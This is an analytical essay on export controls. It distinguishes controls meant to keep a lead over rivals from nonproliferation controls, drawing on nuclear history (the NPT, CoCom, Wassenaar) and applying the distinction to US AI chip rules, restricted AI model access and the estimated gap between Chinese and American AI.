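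Coercion alone would demand too much of the superpowers. Suppose, for illustration, that thirty states could build a bomb and that forcing each one to stop required the same amount of money, goodwill and risk. Forcing all thirty would require thirty times that amount, which is probably more than the superpowers would accept. If 27 abstained willingly, the superpowers would have to force only three. The bargain makes enforcement feasible by keeping the number of targets small, and enforcement against those few keeps the bargain attractive to the rest.

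Both superpowers had to take part, to share the burden and because neither could safely act alone. If the United States had forced West Germany to renounce the bomb while the Soviet Union let its allies build one, the Soviet bloc would have gained an advantage. A country under American pressure might also have turned to Moscow for help. So each superpower had to restrain its own allies and refuse to help countries the other was pressing.

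Coe and Vaynman think the superpowers could have pushed for a treaty in the 1950s but saw an advantage in letting selected allies have nuclear weapons. The superpowers changed course after seeing that an ally with its own bomb needed its patron less. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command in 1966. China quarrelled openly with Moscow and tested a bomb in 1964. Coe and Vaynman call the resulting arrangement collusion because the two governments reached it in private, sometimes disguised it, and acted at the expense of particular states.

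Coe and Vaynman draw their evidence from archives and a data set. Once the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on the wording of Article I of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, they pressed reluctant states to accept the treaty. Later they worked together when a third country's nuclear activity looked suspicious, and avoided helping or reassuring states that sought nuclear weapons. A well-known case from August 1977 fits this pattern. Soviet officials told Washington that a satellite had spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert, and both governments pressed South Africa not to test. The data set covers how the superpowers reacted to states that failed to join the treaty or comply with it, and Coe and Vaynman report that it supports their model.

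The historian Leopoldo Nuti, another reviewer in *Article Review Forum 68*, doubts the theory's account of motives. Nuti argues that Soviet leaders worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers' growing ability to destroy each other forced them to stabilise Europe. In this view, better relations helped produce the treaty. Nuti cites a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was "directed against the FRG" (West Germany) and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. When India did test, Moscow did not criticise it, because India was a useful counterweight to China.

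American governments also enforced the rule selectively. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States wanted Pakistan's help and temporarily set aside its objections to the Pakistani nuclear programme. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, said so openly at the time. These cases weaken Coe and Vaynman's account of when and why collusion began more than their account of how it worked. They show that either superpower might stop enforcing the rule against a country it needed for something else.

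The political scientist Julia Macdonald points out that the model assumes two superpowers, and asks whether China would want to collude with the United States as the Soviet Union did. Petrovics (2026) argues in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* that competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding the cooperation the system depends on, though all three still have an interest in restoring it.

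### The argument for nonproliferation controls

The superpowers may have wanted the rule against spreading weapons because they were colluding. Justifying it to other states requires showing that the danger grows as more states have the weapons, that denying access delays or deters states that want them, and that the rule can be defended to the states it binds. Controls meant to keep a lead over rivals do not depend on consent in the same way, since nobody asks China to agree to stay behind.

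Denying a state the equipment to make nuclear material can delay its weapons programme. A simple bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or some tens of kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and making either is usually the hardest part of a programme. A government that cannot buy a plant to make them has to build one, which may take many years. In that time other states may discover the programme, or a new government may drop it. Researchers disagree about how often denial has worked this way, partly because it is seldom used alone. Bell (2023) lists other American tools, including pressure on allies such as Taiwan and Sweden, sanctions, and leverage over civilian nuclear energy.

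### Waltz and Sagan on whether spread is dangerous

Kenneth Waltz, an influential theorist of international relations, denied that the world becomes more dangerous as more states get nuclear weapons. In a 1981 paper subtitled *More May Be Better*, he argued that states start wars when they expect to gain more than they lose, and that with conventional weapons they often misjudge this. He thought nuclear weapons make that mistake much less likely, because anyone can see what losing several cities would mean. He also argued that even a poor country can deter a strong one, because a small nuclear force is enough if an attacker cannot be sure of destroying all of it. Waltz wanted nuclear weapons to spread slowly, so that each new nuclear state and its neighbours would have time to adjust.

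Scott Sagan, a political scientist who debated Waltz for years, replied that military organisations handle the weapons and often fail to do what a rational state would want. Deterrence is stable only if an armed state does not attack a rival that is still building its first weapons, both sides build forces that can survive a surprise attack, and nobody launches by accident or without authority.

Sagan found American failures, or near failures, on each count. In the early Cold War some senior officers favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could build a large arsenal, and civilian leaders refused. The Air Force planned to rely on exposed overseas bases until outside analysts showed how easily a surprise attack could destroy the bombers there. On October 25, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an airfield in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder,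 shot at it and raised the sabotage alarm. At another base, in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots in nuclear-armed fighters headed for the runway before an officer stopped them.

New holders may well handle their weapons less safely than existing holders. They have less money for safety devices, their generals may not answer to civilians, and if the enemy is next door, they have only minutes to work out whether an alarm is real.

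Waltz and Sagan both cited the Kargil war of 1999 as support for their views. Pakistani troops crossed the line that divides Kashmir a year after India and Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons. Sagan stressed that the Pakistani army had planned the operation believing that the bomb would protect it from a large Indian response. Waltz stressed that the fighting stayed within a small area and ended in under three months. The war is hard to reconcile with the idea that nuclear neighbours do not fight, but it gives some support to the idea that they fight carefully.

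The spread of nuclear weapons may do harm on balance even if Waltz is right that they make war less likely, because a nuclear war would be so much worse. Suppose two neighbours without the bomb have a 20 percent chance, over a generation, of a war that kills 100,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 20,000. If nuclear weapons cut the chance of war to 1 percent but raise the number killed to 5 million, expected deaths rise to 50,000. The chance of war would have to fall to 0.4 percent to keep expected deaths at 20,000.

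Nobody knows whether the real figure is that low. The absence of nuclear war since 1945 is weaker evidence than it looks, because even with a 1 percent risk every year, the chance of getting through eighty years would have been about 45 percent. Each new holder also adds a relationship with every existing one, so nine holders make 36 pairs and twenty would make 190, though most of those pairs would not be enemies. Because the stakes are so lopsided, the burden of proof seems to lie with those who would let the number of holders rise.

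Some writers would allow exceptions for particular countries. An essay in American Affairs calls a "one-size-fits-all" policy a serious error and objects to American efforts to keep Ukraine and Germany from having nuclear weapons. A Ukrainian bomb might have deterred Russia. But if Coe and Vaynman are right, other states abstain because they expect the rule to hold for their peers, so an exception for one country gives others less reason to abstain.

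The superpowers' opposition to the spread of nuclear weapons is weak evidence that it endangers everyone. According to Mark Bell's study of Britain in the 1950s, which Macdonald discusses, the country's new nuclear weapons seem to have made its government more willing to support its junior allies and to act without the United States. The US government might well have disliked that even if the weapons had made Britain's region safer.

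### The charge that the rule freezes an unequal order

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep nuclear weapons, based on when they tested one and regardless of how they have behaved since, but forbids most other countries to have them. Indian officials have objected to this from the beginning. In 1998 Jaswant Singh, soon to be India's foreign minister, called it "nuclear apartheid".

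One answer is that states bound by the rule benefit because it also binds their neighbours. The best evidence comes from Brazil and Argentina, which both rejected the treaty. The forum by Gavin and colleagues describes how the two countries, which regarded each other as rivals, agreed on mutual nuclear restraint outside the treaty, in part to keep the United States at a distance. Each evidently saw some value in the other not having nuclear weapons. This argument justifies abstention by countries like these two, but it does not explain why five other countries may keep their weapons.

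A second answer is that states consented to the treaty. About 190 have joined, any of them may leave, and most probably did prefer the treaty to the alternative. The collusion theory, however, implies that consent was least genuine among the few states that wanted the bomb and gave it up under pressure, and these were the states whose consent mattered most.

The five's promise to share technology in return, which defenders can also cite, was worth less than it looks. The historian Dane Swango, whose work the same forum reviews, found that the United States was already offering civilian nuclear assistance before the treaty and did not make joining a condition for receiving it. The promise also gave little incentive to the countries that caused most concern, because those closest to a bomb already had the technology. The 2008 exception for India further weakened the link between joining the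 treaty and receiving technology.

The record on nuclear disarmament is mixed. The world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000, nearly all because of American and Russian cuts. But all five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty still have their weapons, China is building more, and New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range warheads, expired in February 2026.

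More disarmament would not necessarily bring better compliance. Scheinman (2021), in *Crossing the Nonproliferation-Disarmament Divide*, finds only thin evidence connecting disarmament steps to particular nonproliferation results. That is a reason to doubt disarmament as a tool, but the five are still bound by their promise. The inequality is much easier to defend as a stage on the way to disarmament, which is how Article VI treats it, than as a permanent arrangement.

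NPT members argue over these issues at review conferences, normally held every five years. The most recent ended in May 2026 without agreement. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames deadlock over one regional issue, Iran, and notes that regional issues had also prevented agreement in 2015 and 2022. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026) described divisions across disarmament, nonproliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain. If Khotcholava is right, keeping Iran off the agenda would have resolved little of the disagreement.

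### Who sells and who refuses

Many governments have helped nuclear weapons spread, despite the danger. In *Exporting the Bomb* (2010), the political scientist Matthew Kroenig explains this by military reach. When a country gets the bomb, states that can send forces into its region can no longer threaten or invade it so easily, while states without such reach lose little. Kroenig therefore expects states to give sensitive nuclear help when they cannot project power over the recipient, when the two share an enemy, and when no superpower patron is there to object. France's help to Israel in the 1950s fits well, since both saw Egypt as an enemy.

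The political scientist Nicholas Miller, writing in the forum by Gavin and colleagues, compares this theory with newer archival work and finds that they match poorly. Britain was weaker than the United States but worried more about the spread of centrifuges. Britain and Canada also wanted stricter rules in the suppliers' group than the Americans did. West Germany agreed in 1975 to sell Brazil enrichment and reprocessing technology, mainly for the money, although it depended on the United States for its defence. The great powers also do not look very farsighted in these records. Miller describes them as "learning on the job", since they completed the treaty only after China's test and formed the suppliers' group only after India's.

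Gheorghe argues that when many countries sell nuclear technology, a buyer can play them off against one another to get a lower price, better equipment and looser conditions. In 1955, while American officials were arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay, Homi Bhabha, the head of India's nuclear programme, accepted an invitation to Moscow. The Indians then kept the Americans guessing about what the Soviets had offered. A seller that insisted on strict inspection risked losing the order to one that did not. Washington sold reactors partly because it thought it could control how India used American reactors better than how it used another country's.

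Gheorghe argues that only great powers can stop this competition, by getting all the sellers to accept the same conditions. This works best when there is only one great power and worst when there are several in intense rivalry. Gheorghe's count of new nuclear states fits this pattern. Seven states acquired nuclear weapons between 1945 and 1974, when the superpowers were most hostile, and two between 1975 and 1990. From 1991 to 2014, North Korea acquired them and South Africa gave them up.

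However, there are only ten cases, and the treaty and the suppliers' group appeared at about the time new cases became less frequent, so the effect of milder rivalry cannot be separated from the effect of the rules. The two theories may also explain different transactions. Kroenig's fits secret help to a friendly state with a weapons programme, such as France's to Israel, while Gheorghe's fits commercial sales, such as West Germany's to Brazil.

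The early 1980s are harder for Gheorghe's theory to explain. Gheorghe treats all of 1975 to 1990 as a period of mild rivalry, but those years include the invasion of Afghanistan and a severe confrontation over missiles in Europe. The two superpowers ran the suppliers' group together "without interruption" throughout the period, according to the nuclear analyst Mark Hibbs, whom Gheorghe quotes. Hostility may be a greater obstacle to setting up such a group than to keeping one going, since by the 1980s American and Soviet officials already had agreed rules and a shared interest in applying them.

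## How to tell the two kinds of control apart

The text of an export rule rarely shows which aim the rule serves, and officials in the same government may support it for different reasons. Six tests help to classify a rule.

| Test | Frontier control | Nonproliferation control |
|---|---|---|
| Who is the target? | One rival or a few, usually named | Anyone who lacks the weapon, allies included |
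| What counts as success? | A longer lead | Fewer holders, or later ones |
| Is the threshold fixed, or does it move? | It depends on the leading edge, so officials keep having to reconsider it | It depends on what the weapon requires, so it can stay the same for decades |
| Is the main rival a target or a possible enforcer? | A target | A possible enforcer |
| Would the controlling state accept the same limit on itself or its allies? | No | On allies, usually; on itself, sometimes |
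| What would end the control? | The rivalry fades, or the rival catches up | The weapon loses its danger, or so many have it that denial is pointless |

In the threshold test, a fixed number proves little until one knows what it was based on. The nuclear suppliers' strength limit for aluminium tubes is based on what a centrifuge rotor needs, and progress in metallurgy does not change that. Limits on AI chips are based on what the best products can do at the time, but a government that wants the largest possible lead may still leave such a limit unchanged for years.

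The tests about rivals and allies deserve the most weight because they concern actions that have real drawbacks for a government. Running a control jointly with a rival means sharing information with it, and denying an ally the technology strains the alliance. Mentioning weapons of mass destruction in the preamble to a rule has almost no drawbacks.

### Britain in 1946

British scientists helped design the first atomic bombs at Los Alamos, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill privately agreed that their countries would keep collaborating after the war. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946 ended the collaboration by barring the transfer of weapons information to any foreign country. Most members of Congress did not know about the agreement.

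On several tests, the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 was a nonproliferation control. It applied to every country, including the closest US ally. It also had an end point of a sort, since Congress could allow exchanges on industrial uses of atomic energy once effective international safeguards existed. In June 1946 the United States had offered to give up its own bombs under a plan for international control, but it wanted inspection in place first, and the Soviet Union refused.

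However, the United States was then the only country with the bomb. Stopping the bomb's spread and keeping the largest possible lead therefore required the same policy, so no test can tell the two aims apart in this case. News of a Soviet spy ring in Canada broke while Congress was working on the bill, so many members were probably thinking more about the Soviet Union than about Britain.

The two aims diverged when other countries got the bomb. The Soviet Union tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. In 1958 Congress amended the law so that the United States could share weapon designs with allies that had made substantial progress on their own, which at the time meant Britain. Withholding designs from Britain no longer kept the number of nuclear states down, but withholding them from the Soviet Union might still slow the improvement of a rival's arsenal. The ban on sharing with the Soviet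 Union had therefore become a frontier control, one meant to keep a lead, in 1949, although its wording had not changed.

### China before its 1964 test

In the early 1960s China was about to become a nuclear state, and American officials also expected it to become a much more dangerous rival. In July 1963 President Kennedy told Averell Harriman, his negotiator in Moscow, to find out whether the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would help prevent a Chinese bomb or accept American action against it. Khrushchev played the danger down. President Johnson's advisers raised the matter again with the Soviet ambassador in September 1964, and he treated a Chinese bomb as inevitable. China tested one on October 16. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified files in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000).

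The United States sought Soviet help in stopping China from getting nuclear weapons. Asking its main rival to help enforce a control suggests nonproliferation, but the evidence is weaker than usual here because China was a rival of both countries, and the United States might also have wanted Soviet help in holding it back. The officials' fears don't settle the motive either, since they worried both about what a nuclear-armed China would do in Asia and that India or Japan would build nuclear weapons too.

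Events after the test are more informative. Preventing a Chinese bomb was no longer possible, and within four years the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state, but the Western trade embargo on China continued. According to Ford (2022), in *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World*, CoCom's restrictions were tougher on China than on the Soviet Union until 1972. Britain and several other members had stopped treating China more strictly in 1957, so in its later years the difference was mainly American policy. CoCom then relaxed its rules for China in stages, as the United States came to see China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, and by 1983 it classed China as a "friendly, nonaligned country".

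The relaxation followed the change in relations, as one would expect of a frontier control. It cannot have been a response to less nuclear danger, because China had far more nuclear weapons in 1983 than in 1965. Nuclear controls in the same period did not loosen for friends. CNAS's *Dual-Use Technology and U.S. Export Controls* (2023) describes how the United States used its dominance of commercial nuclear energy in the 1970s to restrain both Taiwan and South Korea.

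### Wassenaar: CoCom's lists without its target

CoCom's declared target was the Soviet bloc. Members had to notify one another before selling listed goods there, and any one of them could veto a sale. By 1993 they thought the embargo was hindering market reform in Russia, and they had a new worry after discovering how far Iraq's weapons programmes had got before the Gulf War. They closed CoCom in March 1994, and 33 states founded its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, in July 1996. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson, 1999) describes how Wassenaar kept the practice of common lists but dropped both the declared target and the veto.

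Much of the negotiation was about whether to admit Russia, which had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The United States pressed to start without Russia. European governments thought that a group without it would be ineffective and lack legitimacy, and the United States gave way in June 1995. The first plenary meeting then broke down because Russian delegates objected to telling other members promptly when Russia approved a sale that one of them had refused.

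The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members informally had Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea in mind, but could not agree to name them in the text. Each member decides on its own exports. If it licenses a sale essentially identical to one that another member refused in the past three years, it must tell that member within 60 days, but the goods may have left by then.

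Most of the tests put the Wassenaar Arrangement on the nonproliferation side. Russia, the former main rival, is a member, and any state with adequate export controls and responsible policies can apply. But the lists cover computers, telecommunications equipment and machine tools, the same kinds of goods that CoCom had used to keep Soviet forces behind. Each government also writes its own licensing policy, so it can use a Wassenaar entry either to keep a lead over a rival or to stop the spread of weapons. An American official may block the sale of a listed machine to China to hold back the Chinese military, while a Dutch official approves the same sale because it poses no proliferation risk in his view.

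CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* recounts that when China began Project 909, a state programme to make its own chips, in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German firms sold it manufacturing equipment while American regulators were still discussing applications from American companies. Under CoCom's rules, the United States could have vetoed sales to a listed destination.

Any Wassenaar member can veto a change to the lists, though none can veto another member's exports. This gave Russia a great deal of power after it invaded Ukraine, also a member, in February 2022. Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein pointed out in the trade journal WorldECR (2022) that the group could not remove Russia unless every member, including Russia, agreed. According to CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy*, the group now has 42 members, meets in full session once a year, and can take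 up to three years to add a technology.

Russia has blocked updates to the Wassenaar Arrangement's control lists for some kinds of technology but not others. The Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) records that at their December 2025 session members updated the entries on lasers, cameras, parachutes and paragliders, and removed certain underwater vision systems that no longer had military significance. WorldECR's *EU moves to consolidate export control powers after Russia blocks multilateral agreements* (2025) links Russia's veto to an EU update covering quantum computers, chipmaking equipment and advanced computing chips. These are close to the leading edge, where Russia needs foreign suppliers and where the United States most wants to hold China back.

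Other members have worked around the veto. In 2024, France, Britain, Canada, Italy, Japan and others added such items to their national control lists. That September, the United States began to waive some of its licence requirements for exports to countries with equivalent controls.

The European Union had a legal difficulty, because its common list is supposed to follow decisions of the suppliers' groups, and Wassenaar had made none. The European Commission (2025) reported that all the member states had accepted further commitments "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement", and it added the items on that basis. A second round, which included equipment for inspecting the masks used to print the most advanced chips, took effect on November 20, 2026.

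A smaller group resembling CoCom has formed within Wassenaar and still uses the Wassenaar name. The group has no common veto over exports, and the EU's list doesn't name an enemy. Members can agree on which exports need a licence without agreeing on whom to refuse.

### Why rivalry damages some controls more than others

Ford, the US assistant secretary of state for nonproliferation until 2021, argues that controls on weapons of mass destruction can survive rivalry between great powers, but that controls on advanced conventional arms mostly cannot. When another state gets nuclear weapons, a great power's own arsenal counts for less, even a small state can offset its conventional strength, and an accident or miscalculation with one more country could start a nuclear war. Great powers face these problems whether they are enemies or friends, which is why Washington and Moscow could draft the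 nuclear treaty together during the Cold War.

Great powers have no such common interest in controlling advanced conventional arms. Ford thinks that Wassenaar and the missile regime, as they developed after the Cold War, rested on the assumption that the major powers had stopped competing and needed only to keep dangerous technology from a few outcast states. When competition returned, each power wanted to deny such technology to its rivals and supply it to its friends. Ford recommends tiers of control that follow this pattern. He adds that allies with good conventional weapons have less reason to want a nuclear bomb, so spreading conventional weapons may help to limit the spread of nuclear ones.

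Ford's argument also explains why the missile regime is hard to classify. Its members set limits to stop the spread of vehicles for nuclear weapons, but many drones and missiles above those limits are now ordinary military equipment. In 2020 the United States decided to treat large drones that fly slower than 800 kilometres an hour more leniently, partly so that it could sell them to allies. It no longer wanted those allies to observe the limit, so to that extent the control was no longer meant to stop the spread of weapons.

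The evidence since 2022 supports a weaker form of Ford's argument. Ford concedes that the Nuclear Suppliers Group was already deadlocked over admitting India and over whether buyers must accept the latest inspection standard. Suppliers that don't insist on that standard, such as Russia and China, can use this as a selling point. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI found that the war in Ukraine had affected the work of all four export control groups, not only Wassenaar.

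The group on chemical and biological weapons seems to be working better. All participants in the Australia Group (2026) reaffirmed their commitment at its June 2026 meeting. But neither Russia nor China belongs to it, so this is not evidence that rivals can cooperate. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a better test because it includes both. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) lists it among the groups whose 2025 decisions the EU adopted. Rivals can apparently still maintain existing rules on nuclear exports, but there is much less sign that they can agree on strict new ones.

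### Chips, models and code-breaking

The October 2022 chip rule was a frontier control, although one of its stated reasons sounds like nonproliferation. When BIS announced the rule, it said that China used the technology to produce advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, and to speed up military decisions. China had been a nuclear power for 58 years, so BIS could only have meant better weapons in the hands of an existing holder. The rule singled out China, and CSIS said its purpose was to "halt or at least delay" an advanced Chinese chip industry. Washington asked Japan and the Netherlands for matching controls, but did not plan to limit its own chips or theirs.

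The destination on a licence form is a poor guide to a control's purpose, because both kinds of control can reach third countries. BIS imposed the American licence requirements for Malaysia and Brazil because chips might go on from there to China. Under nonproliferation controls, an exporter may likewise need a licence to send machine tools to Dubai because others have gone from there to Iran. To identify the purpose, one has to ask whether officials would still object if the goods stayed where they were sent. For the chips the answer seems to be no, which makes these licences part of the frontier control on China.

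The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration dropped, is harder to classify. It would have capped chip sales even to NATO members such as Poland, much as a nonproliferation control restrains allies. But it left 18 favoured partners almost unrestricted and kept the tightest rules for China and other embargoed countries.

The same tests apply when an AI developer, rather than a state, restricts a technology. In April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected organisations, mainly so that they could find and repair software flaws before attackers had similar tools. The restriction excluded nearly everyone, including Americans, because of what the model could do. It is also useful only for a time, because the danger falls as defenders repair the flaws and other developers' models eventually become able to do the same.

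All of that resembles nonproliferation. But the first models to cross a danger threshold are also the most advanced, and the organisations chosen to use them are mostly American. A Chinese official could reasonably see the restrictions as a frontier control, meant to keep a lead over rivals and justified on safety grounds. That objection would be easier to answer if Chinese banks and hospitals could also apply for access, or at least got the repairs quickly.

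The code-breaking findings of December 2026 raise the same problem more sharply. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first, and they did not name the algorithms or release their methods. They said the weaknesses were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

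The companies' conduct fits nonproliferation. They are keeping a means of attack from everyone outside a small circle while users move to something safer, and they have less reason for secrecy as users switch. The US government's position is less clear. The National Security Agency protects American networks and also breaks foreign codes, so it could use the findings to speed up repairs or to read other countries' messages. Using them to read messages would turn the same secret into a frontier control, because its value would depend on rivals staying vulnerable.

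On December 2 the agency urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards, which would make sense under either policy. Britain's cybersecurity agency has confirmed that the discovery is valid after a briefing from the United States, but sharing with a close intelligence partner is also compatible with both. Better evidence would be how soon other governments learn which algorithms to replace, and whether China and Russia are among them. The New York Times reported that the agency had asked both companies to pause this research, but the companies' statement announced no pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser opposed slowing down, arguing that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay in one country or a few laboratories. If she is right, secrecy can only delay the spread of such discoveries, and its value depends on how much of the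 world switches in the meantime.

### Stated reasons or design

These cases raise the question of whether a control's official reason should decide its label. In July 2026 China's commerce ministry barred exports of dual-use goods to 14 European organisations, including the German arms maker Rheinmetall. Xinhua's *China adds 14 EU entities to export control list* (2026) gives the purpose as safeguarding national security and meeting "international non-proliferation obligations". It also quotes a ministry spokesperson as saying the measure responded to the EU's sanctions on 14 companies from mainland China and Hong Kong.

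The measure was retaliation, which the six tests don't cover. It targets as many firms as the EU had sanctioned, and its natural end point is the lifting of those sanctions rather than any change in who has which weapons. Nothing in its design suggests nonproliferation, and the talk of nonproliferation closely follows the opening article of China's export control law. It isn't much of a frontier control either, since a list chosen to mirror the EU's is a poor way to hold Europe back technologically.

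Governments have a standing reason to describe their controls as nonproliferation. Wolf and Weinstein explain that, apart from the new measures against Russia and Belarus, most American allies' laws let them control unlisted goods only on grounds such as weapons of mass destruction or an arms embargo. An official who wants to hold back a rival's chip industry may have no legal power to do so on those grounds alone. Nonproliferation also sounds better abroad because it places obligations on every country.

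It therefore makes sense to classify a control by its design and treat the official reason as one piece of evidence. Design can also mislead, because several agencies may have bargained over a rule until it matched nobody's purpose, and a neutral list can hide a very unequal licensing policy. Private records are often the best evidence of purpose, as with China in 1964, but they usually become available decades later. Until then, what a government refuses to its friends and allows to its rivals is a more reliable guide to its purpose than what it announces.

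### Whether the difference is only one of degree

A sceptic can reply that the two labels mark the ends of a scale. Ford's own proposals support this view, since he would list China and Russia as "countries of concern" alongside states like North Korea and adjust the strictness of controls for each destination. Almost any control on frontier technology can also be described as nonproliferation. If each new generation of a weapon is a separate weapon, then keeping a rival one generation behind stops the newest weapon from spreading to it. In 1952 the United States had the hydrogen bomb and the Soviet Union did not, so withholding its design would count as either keeping a lead or nonproliferation.

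Describing a control differently doesn't change the incentives. Two rivals that both have a weapon can work together to keep it from other states, but neither will help the other stay ahead. The Soviet Union would never have helped the United States keep the hydrogen bomb from Soviet scientists, but after getting its own in the 1950s, it had good reason to help keep the bomb from West Germany.

Between any two states at a given time, controls meant to keep a lead therefore differ in kind from controls meant to stop the spread of weapons, though a control can change from one to the other when a rival acquires the weapon. A single rule can serve both aims, but the aims remain distinct.

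The sceptic has a better case when there is no clear definition of having the weapon. A state that tests a nuclear weapon has shown that it has one. No equivalent test exists for AI chips, which differ by degrees of speed, so governments can measure a lead in them but can't sensibly count who has them. They can count holders only if they choose a particular capability, such as breaking a widely used code or writing software that disables a power grid, and agree on how to test for it.

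## How well each kind of control has worked

Since 2023 Chinese AI models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmark scores into one index. That figure doesn't show how much the chip rules contributed. The rules have added five months if Chinese developers would have been two months behind with free access to American chips, and nothing if they would have been seven months behind anyway. The rules may even have shortened the American lead, if scarcity pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods they would otherwise have missed. Epoch's comparison can't be used to measure the lead before and after the rules, because it starts after the first ones of October 2022.

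The number of nuclear states is also an uncertain measure of how well controls have worked. President Kennedy said in March 1963 that he could imagine 15 to 25 of them in the 1970s, and today there are nine. Some of the difference may be because fewer governments wanted the bomb than Kennedy feared.

People also disagree about what would count as success. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom in the Texas National Security Review, point out that CoCom clearly failed if its aim was to stop the Soviet Union from being a military peer. If the aim was to keep a Western lead in military technology, success is harder to judge, because the lead lasted but had several causes. Keeping the lead is the fairer test of a frontier control, but it also depends most on guessing what would have happened without the control.

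### CoCom's record

CoCom was a gentlemen's agreement rather than a treaty, because some member governments did not want to advertise that they were discriminating against Soviet trade. Members' delegates met in Paris to negotiate the lists of controlled exports.

Lind and Mastanduno judge that CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when members had settled on a narrow list of militarily significant goods. The list then grew, partly because an army draws on the whole economy. The Kama River truck plant, which used Western equipment, had seemed harmless until its trucks appeared with the Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979. American presidents also tightened controls to punish Soviet behaviour, such as the trial of a dissident. Members of Congress publicised sales that seemed to have helped the Soviet military, so officials had good reason to refuse sales they were unsure about.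 In the 1980s the Defense Department still insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

The Bucy Report, which the Defense Department published in 1976, gave a more considered reason for expansion. It argued for protecting the know-how to design and manufacture a product rather than the product, since a buyer who learns to make a machine can make as many as it likes. The department then drew up a list of critical technologies in fifteen broad areas, from computer networking to underwater systems. The problem is that knowledge of how to make computers serves civilian and military factories alike, whereas officials can at least ask who will use a particular computer. The report even objected to widespread commercial use of computers, arguing that it added to the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" for advanced technology.

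Members' discipline weakened in the 1970s. They could ask for exceptions, and during détente these ran into the thousands every year. The Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings, and the sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles. When the United States asked for more exceptions, the other members did too.

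The best-known violation of CoCom's rules was discovered in 1987, when American analysts found that Soviet submarines had far better propellers than the Soviet Union had made before. Investigators traced the propellers to computer-controlled milling machines at a Leningrad shipyard, sold by Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway. The new propellers were quieter, which made the submarines much harder for NATO to track. Toshiba had earlier turned the Soviet buyers down, but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling them similar equipment.

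People usually cite this case as CoCom's great failure, and it was expensive. It is also some of the best evidence that the control had been having some effect, because Soviet propellers improved so much once the machines arrived.

Estimates of the overall effect are rough. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The department later calculated, using internal KGB documents, that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The two estimates are hard to reconcile, though they may not measure quite the same thing. Both come from people with a stake in strict controls, who had reason to credit the controls with a lead and to blame theft for its loss.

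Soviet theft of Western technology was extensive. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB agents were collecting foreign technology, about sixty of them based at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley. The CIA's deputy director said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology the Soviets had.

Lind and Mastanduno argue that the Soviet Union stayed behind mainly because of its own economy. Factory managers had quotas to meet, and they risked missing them if they tried a new process. Soviet engineers copied American chips, but by the time they could produce a copy in quantity, American firms were making newer ones.

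Denial does not seem to have caused this weakness, even though a stolen machine comes without the supplier's engineers, training or spare parts. The Soviet chemical industry bought plants openly from Western firms, whose staff helped to set them up, and the technology still did not spread. The managers of one plant made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both hands and three turns anticlockwise. Lind and Mastanduno are therefore probably right about Soviet industry as a whole, though the milling machines show that denying a particular item could still matter a great deal.

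### How far behind Chinese AI is

Chinese firms compete in world markets and have used imported technology to build leading industries in solar panels and batteries. If the Soviet Union lagged in the Cold War mainly because its economy was inefficient, the chip controls must slow China without the benefit of a similar weakness.

Epoch AI found that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025 and ranged from four to fourteen. Later estimates mostly fall between four and eight months. The American government's testing centre, CAISI, evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, which anyone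 can download and many of which are Chinese, have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

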